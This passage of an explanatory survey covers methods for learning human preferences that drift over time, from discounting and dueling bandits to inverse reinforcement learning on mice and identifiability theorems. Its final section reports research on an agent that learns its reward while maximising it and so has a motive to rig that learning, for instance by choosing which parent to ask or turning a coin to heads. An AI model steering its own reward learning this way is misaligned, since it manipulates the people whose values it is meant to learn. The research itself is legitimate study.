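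In the third test, they calculated γ for sudden changes from the step at which the change occurred. Their formula reduces the weight of comparisons from before the change to less than 1 per cent of the newest ones' weight. A real learner would not know that step, so this result is more favourable than the method would be in practice. (The printed formula for gradual drift in the same test has its two weights swapped. It would jump to the new reward, drift back to the old one, and then jump again.)

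None of these tests used drift observed in real people. The survey answers came from real people, but answers from another country stood in for the same people's later answers. To observe real drift, researchers would have to ask the same people again, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes. It collects a second judgement of a model's answer later, when people may have seen how the advice worked out. A changed judgement could therefore reflect new information rather than new values.

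### How fast to forget

Suppose a person's preference between two options was stable for a long time and then reversed ten comparisons ago. If each new comparison multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by γ, the comparisons from before the reversal have γ¹⁰ of the total weight. This is 60 per cent if γ is 0.95, so the learner still follows the old preference. If γ is 0.9, it is 35 per cent, and the learner has already switched.

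| γ | Weight on the old preference after ten comparisons | Comparisons until the new preference has more weight | Equally weighted comparisons that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 7 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 2 | 6 |

The last column shows how forgetting limits precision. Even if the person has made thousands of choices, a learner with a γ of 0.9 estimates her preference no more precisely than it would from 19 equally weighted ones. With a γ of 0.7, the last two answers outweigh all earlier ones. Someone who departs from a fixed preference 20 per cent of the time, as people did on the hardest kidney comparisons, will do so twice in a row 4 per cent of the time, and each time the learner's estimate of her preference will wrongly reverse.

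*BECON* (2026), a method for pursuing several goals whose weights drift, quantifies the trade-off between using too few observations and using outdated ones. If a learner uses the last L observations, the error from having too few is proportional to 1/√L, while the upper limit on the error from outdated ones is proportional to L + 1 and to the speed of drift. When L is large, the sum of the two is smallest if L is proportional to the speed of drift to the power −2/3. If preferences drift eight times as fast, the learner should therefore use a quarter as many observations, and its error will still double.

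The best γ thus depends on how fast preferences drift, and there is little evidence on that. The slow rise in prediction errors in the kidney study suggests a γ close to 1 for moral choices made over a few days, but it is weak evidence about drift over years.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses a million records of what real users engaged with online. It follows 1,554 cases, each a single user's interest in a single category. In 77 per cent the user kept coming back, in 13 per cent the interest faded, and 1 per cent were short bursts. Engagement is very different from a value ordering, but these figures illustrate the problem with a single discount. A γ low enough to drop the fading interests promptly would also discard useful evidence about the many more that lasted.

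Likewise, if a person changes her mind about autonomy, the learner should keep what it knows about how she ranks privacy and safety. *PEARL* (2026) attempts this selective forgetting. It explores again only along the preference dimensions where its predictions have started to go wrong, and stops when the errors there fall. Its data include real people's ratings of chatbot answers, but the experimenters again created the drift artificially, by inverting the ratings.

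Developers can also train the existing model further on new comparisons without going back to the old ones. The model then forgets as a side effect of training, at a rate nobody sets. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about how much a model forgets this way, and examines whether the amount depends on how the old and new objectives are related.

### The unavoidable cost of change

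Research on dueling bandits shows that there is a limit to how well even a cleverer rule can follow changes quickly while staying precise. In the dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and observes which one wins, with a probability that depends on the pair. Its regret in each round is the best option's chance of beating each of the two picked options, averaged over the two, minus one half. The learner has to balance trying options it has little data on against picking those that have done well.

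Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the winning probabilities change over time and compare the learner with whatever is best at each moment. They prove that if the probabilities change S times in T rounds, every algorithm has some case in which its total regret is at least of the order of

√(S × K × T).

The proof divides the rounds into S equal periods and makes a randomly chosen option slightly better than the rest in each. Nothing learned in one period helps in the next, so the learner has to search again. Each search lasts T/S rounds and adds about √(K × T/S) to the regret. Over S periods the total is about √(S × K × T), so four times as many periods double the regret.

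For gradual drift, V is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any winning probability from one round to the next. The regret is at least of the order of (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Drift eight times as fast doubles this minimum regret, the same relation as in BECON's formulas.

Saha and Gupta also give an algorithm whose regret matches both limits, apart from logarithmic factors. After every round, it adds a small amount of weight to each option so that none falls too low to recover. The prediction step in Bayesian tracking has the same effect. But to match the limit, the algorithm has to know S or V in advance. When it doesn't know S, its regret bound grows in proportion to S rather than √S, so with 16 changes the bound is four times as large.

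Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) removed this requirement in *ANACONDA*. Their algorithm drops an option once another has beaten it by a clear enough margin, and restarts when no options are left. Because a dropped option might later become the best, the algorithm brings all dropped options back for a while at random times. Its regret is at most of the order of K × √(S × T), again leaving out logarithmic factors, where S now counts only changes in which option is best. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three options always beats the other two 55 per cent of the time, while those two swap places every round. This would count as a change every round under the earlier theory, but never under the new one.

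This helps a system that only has to recommend something. A shop that wants to offer a customer her favourite alarm can ignore changes among the alarms she likes less. A system meant to learn her whole ordering has to track those changes too, and these results don't limit how many pairs of lower-ranked alarms it may put in the wrong order.

The algorithm also assumes that in every round one option beats each of the others more than half the time. People with gaps in their orderings may have no such option. The person in the three-value example might at first choose evenly between privacy and autonomy, so neither would qualify. Kleine Buening and Saha leave open what a learner should aim for in that case.

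If preferences can change without limit, an opponent can keep any algorithm's average regret above some fixed positive level by waiting for each choice and then making a different option the best.

### When correct answers form a cycle

A reversal of a single preference is easy to see because the same pair gets different answers. A change in an ordering can make answers conflict even if nobody asks the same question twice. Suppose a person prefers A to B in January, B to C in February and C to A in March, and each answer is correct when she gives it. A single change could explain this: she ranked them A, B, C in January, then A fell to the bottom, so her ordering was B, C, A in both later months. But the pooled answers form a cycle, so no single ordering fits all three.

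A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores the dates gives all three options the same score, because each has won once and lost once. DPO would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the reference policy. Both methods would model her as indifferent, although she had a definite ranking every month.

Discounting older answers breaks the cycle. If γ is 0.5 per month, the three answers have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and B's fitted score is 0.3 above C's, which is 1.3 above A's. For any γ below 1, the fit contradicts only the oldest answer, so the order stays the same, and in this case it is correct.

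However, the same three answers fit another history. She may have ranked the options A, B, C until February and then moved C to the top. Her present ordering is then C, A, B, and the discounted fit puts B first even though it is now her last choice. Asking her again about A and B would distinguish the two histories, which no discount can do. A cycle therefore shows which old answer to check, although it could also come from noise or from preferences that are circular. A learner that uses only fitted scores can't detect the cycle, because scores always form a consistent ranking.

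Uneven data make the problem worse. Suppose A did fall to the bottom, and the learner has 50 comparisons of A and B from January but only five of B and C from February and five of C and A from March. Without a discount, the fit gives A, C, B, the reverse of her present ordering. The fit would put B above A only if γ were below 0.17 per month, which would discard almost everything more than a month or two old.

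*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO's ranking of answers also depends on the mix of data when the comparisons come from people who disagree with each other. DPO then ranks each answer by how often it would beat the other answers in the dataset, so the ranking depends on which answers the developers included. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reversed the order of the other two. Collecting more data with the same mix would not fix this. Pooling one person's comparisons from different dates should have a similar effect, because DPO treats both kinds of conflict alike.

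Training can get even a consistent ordering wrong if the model is too simple to represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. DPO made the best answer the most likely when trained on ten comparisons of each pair, but the least likely when trained on 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and five of each of the other two pairs.

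The model of the bishops avoids these false cycles because it compares each list only with the ordering for that year, but it needs far more computation. A precaution that needs less computation is to ask about all pairs at about the same rate in every period, so that discounting old comparisons doesn't reduce the weight of some pairs more than others.

### Forecasting the trend

A learner that discounts old comparisons always lags somewhat behind current preferences. It could try to correct for this lag by extrapolating the trend. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches on nine centuries of changing values. They worry that AI systems trained on present preferences will entrench present moral mistakes, as a system from an earlier century might have entrenched support for slavery.

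The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, nearly all of it in English. For each century, they trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts. These models stand in for the people of their century. A learner goes through the centuries in order, one per step, collects the models' preferences between pairs of answers, and trains its own model on those preferences. To compare the values of two models, the researchers use 5,104 questions about morality and worldview, summarise each model's answers in 19 numbers, and measure how similar the two sets of numbers are.

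The simplest forecast draws a straight line through the labels of the last two centuries. Labels are +1 if the first answer in a pair is preferred and −1 if the second is. The forecast for the next century is

2 × present label − previous label.

If both labels are +1, the forecast is +1. If the label has just changed from −1 to +1, the forecast is +3, so the pair counts three times as much in training. A discount gives old comparisons a small positive weight, but this forecast gives them a negative one, which pushes the model further away from views people used to hold.

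Forecasting therefore amplifies noise. On questions as hard as the hardest kidney comparisons, noise alone could change about a third of a person's answers between two occasions. The forecast would treat each change as a trend and triple its weight.

Qiu and colleagues tested following and forecasting both with a reward model and with DPO. At each step, they either trained the previous step's model further or started again from the original one. The first test gives a higher score the closer the learner's values are to those of the current century. The second gives more credit for resembling later centuries.

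| Method | Current values, reward model | Current values, DPO | Later values, reward model | Later values, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following, continued training | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Following, fresh start | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast, continued training | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast, fresh start | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order forecast, continued training | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
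| Second-order forecast, fresh start | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

The learner that scored highest for resembling later centuries made no forecast and followed current preferences with DPO. With a reward model, forecasting helped a great deal when the learner started afresh, but the second-order forecast did worse than following current preferences when the learner continued training.

In a third test, the researchers also retrained the stand-ins on the learner's outputs, so the learner influenced the values it was tracking. Second-order forecasting with DPO scored 39.0, slightly ahead of following with a reward model at 38.6. Forecasting with a reward model got no score because it destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

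The researchers call these results exploratory, and the differences may be smaller than they look. As printed, their formula for a first-order forecast repeats the latest labels, which would make it identical to following. Either the formula is off by one order or the gap between 3.6 and 0.6 in the first column is due to chance. They also acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. If the models of neighbouring centuries have similar values, a learner that follows the current century's model will already resemble the next one, and a forecast can add little.

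Even if a system could accurately forecast people's future values, we would still need to decide whether it should act on them before people hold them. Qiu and colleagues avoid assuming that history moves in any particular moral direction, so they measure progress by resemblance to the values of later centuries. If values got worse over time, a learner that correctly anticipated the decline would score well.

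## What behaviour can reveal about changing goals: mice in a maze

A learner can follow or forecast preferences only if feedback shows what they are. When people compare two answers, the learner knows what question they were asked. When it has only their behaviour, it must also infer what they were deciding. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) attempted this with mice, whose goals can change during a single trip.

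The data came from an experiment by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues. Two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours between a home port and a labyrinth with 127 nodes. The researchers had restricted one group's water, and these mice could drink at a port at the end of one branch. The other mice were not thirsty and had no water port. Each mouse made more than a hundred trips into the labyrinth.

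### Goal maps and their weights

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed. Ashwood and colleagues let the reward of each place s change with the time t since the start of a trip:

r_t(s) = α_1(t) × u_1(s) + α_2(t) × u_2(s) + …

Each u is a goal map that gives every node in the labyrinth a number, and each α is that map's weight at time t. Suppose one map has a 1 at the water port and the other has a 1 at home, with zeros everywhere else. If the weights are 3 and 1, the mouse mainly wants water. If they later become 1 and 2, it would rather be at home. The driver who weighed efficiency against sustainability had the same kind of reward, but here the program has to find the maps as well as the weights.

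The maps reduce how much the program has to learn. For a 20-second trip through 127 nodes, it learns 294 numbers for two maps and their weights, instead of 2,540 separate rewards.

The weights follow a random walk:

α(t) = α(t − 1) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The smaller σ is, the more smoothly the weights change. Nothing pulls them back towards an average, unlike the bishops' authority.

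The mouse chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the reward of its current place plus the discounted value it can expect afterwards. With only two possible moves, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the printed formula, the mouse always plans as if its present rewards would last, so it does not foresee that it will soon want to go home.

To fit the model, the program starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the observed moves more probable, then adjusts the weights, and repeats both steps. A penalty discourages large numbers in the maps, and the random walk discourages sudden changes in the weights. The researchers chose σ, the discount factor and the number of maps by testing how well the model predicted trips that were not used to fit it.

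### What the program recovered

Ashwood and colleagues first tested the program on 200 simulated paths through a grid of 25 squares. The simulated animal had a water map and a home map, and over 50 steps its main goal changed from water to home. The program accurately recovered both maps and how their weights changed. But the simulation used the same random walk for the weights and the same formula for choosing moves that the program assumes. The test therefore shows that the program works when its assumptions hold, and they may not hold for real mice.

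The researchers used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar trips by the real mice. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal, when it was still learning the maze, and left 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others. The program treated all the trips in a group as having the same maps and the same changes in weight.

For the thirsty mice, the model inferred a water map and a home map. Water had the higher reward at the start of a trip, but home overtook it after about six seconds. The researchers attribute this to the mice having drunk enough and become tired. For the other mice, the model inferred a home map and what the researchers call an "explore" map, which had high rewards at many nodes and a very low reward at home. The weight on home again rose during the trip. In both groups, the model predicted unseen trips far better than two methods that assume a fixed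 reward.

There may be another explanation for the six seconds. The water port is about six moves from the entrance, and the model allows one move per second, so a mouse that ran straight there would arrive just as home became more rewarding. The mouse may have planned all along to get a drink and go home. A fixed reward for each place cannot represent this plan, because the mouse wants to be at the port only until it has drunk. If the model's description of the situation also recorded whether the mouse had drunk, a fixed reward might be enough. Whether the mouse's goals changed therefore depends partly on what that description includes.

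*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which an animal's rewards and choices depend on what it has done before. The model outperformed versions without this history on simulated and real animal data. Ashwood and colleagues' comparison with fixed rewards therefore shows that a fixed reward for each place isn't enough to explain the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a drifting goal is the missing factor.

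The smoothness of the change may also come from combining trips. If one mouse turns for home after five seconds and another after nine, the weights for the whole group will shift gradually from water to home even though each animal switched abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) refits the labyrinth data using a model with sudden switches between intentions such as "thirsty", "tired" and "exploring", and reports that this model describes complex behaviour better than one with smooth change.

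### Why the answer is unique

Suppose we knew the exact probability of each move a mouse could make from each node at a given second. Two moves from the same node start with the same reward, so the more likely one must lead to a node with a higher expected future reward. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the size of the difference. Because the mouse can also stay where it is, we can compare every node with its neighbours, and so work out the expected future reward of every node in the maze, apart from a constant. Subtracting what the mouse expects to gain later leaves the reward of the node itself, again apart from a constant.

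The constant may differ from one second to the next, so we can't tell whether home became more attractive or everything else became less so. The division into maps is not unique either, like the bishops' hidden scores. A water map and a home map with weights of 3 and 1 give the same rewards as a "water plus home" map with a weight of 2 and a "water minus home" map with a weight of 1. Home's very low score on the "explore" map could partly reflect such a mixture, so the total rewards are better evidence about the mice than the maps.

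The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which excludes another explanation of the same paths.

| Assumption | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Rewards depend only on place and time | The mouse likes certain turns, or wants water only until it has drunk |
| The randomness of choices stays the same | The mouse became more careless |
| The mouse knows the maze | It thinks the water has moved |
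| It discounts future rewards at a constant rate | It became more impatient |
| Trips in a group share the same goals | Different mice changed goals at different times |

Assuming that weights change slowly lets the program learn from fewer trips. With unlimited trips, it could estimate the rewards for each second separately. For the thirsty group, it has only 160 trips to learn from, so it also has to use the moves made in neighbouring seconds. Ashwood and colleagues note that the method needs more than a hundred trips, because a single move may reveal nothing about the goal. A person's commute might provide that many trips, but she would make far too few career choices for the method to work on those.

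### When choices fall from 80 to 60 per cent

The assumption of constant randomness matters even for a choice between two options. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, and a year later only 60 per cent. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the options' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so it has fallen from 1.39 to 0.41. But the scores may not have changed. If we divide the difference by a noise level, the same drop from 80 to 60 per cent occurs when the difference stays at 1.39 and the noise becomes 3.4 times as large.

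| How often she chooses A | Difference in scores if noise is constant | Noise if the difference is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 35 |
| 40% | −0.41 | Impossible |

We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from choices between A and B, however many we observe. In the maze model, the size of the weights also determines how random the moves are, so a mouse that began making more mistakes would look like one that had come to care less about everything.

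Her other choices can help test whether she has become careless in general. Suppose she also used to choose C over D 90 per cent of the time. If all her choices have become 3.4 times as noisy, that figure should fall to 66 per cent. If it is still 90 per cent, general carelessness is not the explanation, though she may have grown careless about A and B in particular. By a similar test, general noise does not explain the change in the thirsty mice, because it would have weakened the pull of both water and home, whereas home's pull grew as water's declined.

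A fall to 40 per cent would rule out noise, which can bring choices closer to an even split but cannot reverse them. It would not show that her values had changed, because she may have read that A is unreliable or be making a systematic error, such as confusing the two products after the shop changed its labels.

### What remains hidden even with perfect data

Mathematicians have worked out how much of a reward function stays hidden when the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves and how noisy its choices are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that rewards depend only on place and let them depend on the action too. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, we can choose the future value v(s) of each place freely and still find a reward that explains the policy:

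f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next place).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a at node s, λ is the level of noise, and γ is the discount factor. Counting the unknowns explains the result. With four actions at each of 127 nodes, there are 508 rewards to infer. The probabilities at each node add up to 1, so the policy gives only three independent numbers per node, or 381 in total. This leaves 127 degrees of freedom undetermined, one for each node.

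For example, suppose a mouse can turn left to a drink or right to an empty arm, after which the trial ends. It usually turns left. The drink may be worth 10 to the mouse, which is discounted to 9 at the moment of choice if γ is 0.9. Or the drink may be worth nothing and the left turn itself may be worth 9. The mouse would behave identically in both cases.

Swapping the arms would distinguish the two explanations, since a mouse that wants water would then turn right. This is an instance of another theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. If two agents have the same reward but sufficiently different surroundings or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward, apart from a constant.

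*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of feedback. Comparisons can reveal more than behaviour. If someone could ask the mouse to compare the left turn alone with the drink alone, its answers would show which one it valued. Comparing only whole trips from the same starting point would not show this, because the total is 9 either way.

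Noise can also help. If an agent always picks the better of two options, its choices show the order but not the size of the difference. If it errs more often when the options are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model, an observer can infer the size from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. Their results also assume that the noise level is known, but it is in doubt when choices fall from 80 to 60 per cent.

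Not knowing part of the reward is often harmless. An assistant that only has to guide the mouse through the same maze can send it left under either explanation. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward learned in one environment may be arbitrarily wrong in another, wherever the two work differently.

### Which results survive when rewards change

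The negative results become worse when the reward can change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if it may change at every step, the observer can choose a separate set of future values for each step. For a 20-second trip through the labyrinth, the number of unknowns rises from 127 to 2,540.

Changing the surroundings works as a remedy here only if the reward stays the same while the observer makes the change. Suppose a researcher swaps the arms an hour later and the mouse then turns left and right equally often. It may have wanted water before and have drunk enough since, or it may have liked turning left and lost the habit. Swapping the arms back and forth between trials would work better, because thirst changes little from one trial to the next. The researcher could also watch two equally thirsty mice in different mazes at the same time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple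 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this approach with several agents. With people, it would require finding individuals who share the same values, which is hard to confirm before learning what those values are.

Another of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorems does not hold at all when the reward can change. It concerns tasks with a deadline, where behaviour usually changes as the deadline approaches. These changes reveal the reward, up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time, the reward for finishing is known and the environment is varied enough. If the reward can change, a shopper who stops comparing prices ten minutes before closing time may be running out of time or may have stopped caring about money.

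The results on comparisons apply at each moment, but they require unlimited comparisons at that moment. A person whose preferences are changing gives at most a few answers before those preferences change again. A learner therefore has to combine answers from different times, so it needs an assumption about how preferences change, such as the random walk. More data cannot entirely replace that assumption if the data arrive no faster than the preferences change.

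### Preferences or irrationality?

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Nobody knows this for people, who forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks, often in systematic ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about a person's reward without knowing how rational she is.

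They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because a planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Without further assumptions, a learner that tries to help her also can't rule out a large loss. Whatever it does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

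Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not help. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
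- She wants to avoid everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Each requires only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, since it must also produce her behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it contains details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate compared with wine. The researchers argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

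We also can't tell a person's reward from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, then reversing both explains it equally well and takes only a little more code. A thirsty mouse that runs to water may want the water and be good at getting what it wants, or it may hate the water and be equally good at getting what it hates. Swapping the arms of the maze doesn't help, because the mouse would follow the water in either case.

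For a learner that tracks change, the result means that any change in behaviour could come entirely from the planner. If we assume that a person's skills and biases stay the same, a change in her behaviour, with the same beliefs and surroundings, does show that her reward changed. But that assumption doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. If the ordinary explanation is that the mouse now wants water less, the reversed one is that it now hates water less, and both fit the behaviour. So we can know that a preference changed without knowing in which direction.

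We reject the reversed explanation because we know, besides the mice's paths, that researchers had restricted their water and that animals need water to live. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that people use to interpret each other "normative" because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. We can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. Their result shows that a learner has to start with some such assumptions and that its conclusions will depend on them, not that learning preferences is impossible.

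Brain measurements can add evidence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward. The inferred rewards correlated at about 0.3 with levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The opposite rewards would have given a correlation of −0.3, so if dopamine rises with reward, the measurement favours the ordinary explanation. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation, far too little to tell whether a particular goal changed at a particular moment.

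### What an even split means

If a person chooses A and B equally often, she may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. She may also be alternating because she likes variety or because her preference keeps changing.

The order of her choices can reveal alternation. If she were tossing a coin, a series of ten choices would strictly alternate only once in 512 attempts on average. A mouse exploring the labyrinth might likewise turn left half the time because it avoids the branch it searched last. A model in which rewards depend only on place and time would treat its turns as random.

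Once the order has made alternation unlikely, the experimenter can make A slightly better and offer the choice again, as with the driver's slightly faster highway. In this small-improvement test, a mouse that was indifferent between the options should now prefer A, while a mouse for which they are incomparable may not.

Scoring each option on two values shows why. Suppose the phone alarm scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for safety, while the automatic alarm scores 2 for both. Neither scores higher on both values, so they are unranked. Improving the phone alarm slightly, to 3.1 and 1.1, leaves them unranked. If each alarm instead had a single score of 2, raising the phone alarm's score to 2.1 would put it ahead.

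The test takes more choices when the improvement is smaller. In the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that adds 0.2 to A's score will lead an indifferent person to choose A 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. An experimenter would need nearly 800 choices for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the person's values could change before she finished. An improvement of 1 would raise the rate to 73 per cent and require only about 35 choices. But an improvement that large might make A better than the other option in every respect, and then even someone who could not rank the original options would choose it.

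The experimenter should also check that the person notices the improvement, by asking her to choose between the old A and the new one. If she nearly always takes the new A over the old one but still splits evenly between the new A and B, that suggests incomparability. It is not conclusive, because two versions of the same alarm are easier to compare than two different alarms. She might have a definite sense of how good each alarm is, but one too imprecise for a small improvement in A to noticeably change how often she picks it over B.

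### Discovering values or changing them

A person may also choose differently because she has found out what she wanted all along. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person with fixed preferences that she doesn't yet know. She repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which has a fixed probability of pleasing her, and she learns these probabilities from how much she enjoys the results. An assistant sees her picks but not her enjoyment, and can replace her pick with another.

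To an observer, learning can look very much like preference drift. Suppose a person sticks with an option as long as it pleases her and switches whenever it doesn't. If A pleases her 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, she will alternate indefinitely between runs of A, which last five choices on average, and runs of B, which last two. The observer could mistake these runs for periods in which she preferred one or the other, although the chance that each will please her never changes.

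Chan and colleagues simulated five learning strategies, with four options and 50 rounds. They compared estimates of a person's preferences that allowed for learning with estimates that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made random mistakes. After five picks, the estimates that ignored learning were less accurate for all five strategies. For three strategies, watching her picks had made these estimates less accurate than they were before the first pick.

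The mistake also made the assistant harmful. One simulated person usually picked whatever had pleased her most often so far. With an assistant that modelled this correctly, she had about two more enjoyable rounds out of 50 than she would have had alone. She had about four fewer with an assistant that treated her picks as settled preferences with random errors. However, an assistant that allowed for learning but assumed the wrong kind often did harm too. The researchers did not test any of this on real people.

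*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes the opposite assumptions, that the person's preferences may be different in every round but she always knows them. Real people probably fall between the two, with preferences that change while they are still learning what they are.

Some writers think people can discover their own values, and should weigh feelings such as pleasure or disgust like any other evidence about what those values are. Suppose a woman feels uneasy about an indoor camera. Her unease could come from valuing privacy or from having just watched a frightening film. If each had a probability of one half beforehand and would be enough to cause the unease, then feeling uneasy raises the probability that she values privacy to two thirds. If she then remembers that she did watch the film, the probability returns to one half.

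Critics reply that there may be nothing fixed to discover. If someone moves to the country and misses the city, she may have learned only what country life is like. If a man's teenage ideals no longer move him at forty, it seems more natural to say that he changed than that he was mistaken about himself. Looking back, people sometimes say they never really wanted something and sometimes say they used to want it. These reports are evidence, but people judge their past from their present point of view, so someone whose values changed may sincerely believe that she always had the new ones.

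The pace of change offers better evidence. Someone who judges an option by her average experience of it will change her mind less and less, because the fifth try counts for a fifth of the average and the hundredth for a hundredth. By contrast, a preference that follows a random walk moves as far on the hundredth day as on the fifth. In the kidney study, the narrowing to fewer features could have come from either discovery or fatigue. The thirsty mice are a clearer case, because they switched their goal from water to home on trip after trip, long after they had learned the maze. Discovering that they liked being at home can't explain the repeated switches.

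An experimenter could also give some people a lot of experience with every option before their first choice. If people without that experience later change their minds only because they are discovering what they like, the experienced group should not change theirs. If preferences drift for other reasons, both groups should change.

But experience can create a preference as well as reveal one, as when someone acquires a taste for coffee. To test for this, the experimenter could have everyone try each option many times, with different people trying the options in different orders. If their final preferences depend on the order, experience has shaped those preferences. If the order makes no difference, the test is inconclusive, since nearly everyone who drinks enough coffee might come to like it, whatever they drank first.

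## When the learner can steer what it learns: the example of asking a parent

If experience can create a preference, whoever chooses a person's experiences has some control over what she will prefer. A learner with that control may gain from using it, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that acts on its present values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when an agent can do this.

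Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time, as a learner must if it has to act while preferences drift. In their example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor, so the child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10, while one who adopts the doctor's gets 1.

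They define a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), given a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. Here, if either parent answers "banker", the banker's reward function gets a probability of 1. Whether the child can steer the conclusion depends on what the parents are likely to answer.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
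|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother favours banking and the father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is riggable if the agent's policy changes the expected conclusion, which is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. The process is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy at every stage.

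A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts that the agent cannot alter. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, so that the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

If the parents agree, their shared opinion determines the right career, whichever parent the child asks. If they answer independently, no fact about the environment determines it. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes the child certain that banking is right, while asking the father makes the child certain that medicine is. A fixed rule would assign this environment only one right career, so it cannot match both answers.

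### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian's expected posterior about a fixed fact equals its prior. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose the learner in the alarm example assigns a 30 per cent probability to the customer already ranking autonomy above safety. As before, she picks the phone alarm nine times in ten if she has that ranking, and half the time if she doesn't. The learner therefore expects her to pick it with probability 0.62, which would raise its estimate to 43.5 per cent. With probability 0.38 she will pick the other alarm, which would lower the estimate to 7.9 per cent. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates is 30 per cent, the same as the prior.

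The same holds for any other question the learner could ask her. Its choice of question affects how much it learns, but no question will raise its estimate on average. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, Armstrong imagines an agent whose reward depends on a coin that someone has already tossed. The agent becomes certain if it looks and stays at 50–50 if it doesn't, but the expected conclusion is the same either way. If the agent turns the coin to heads, the expected conclusion changes.

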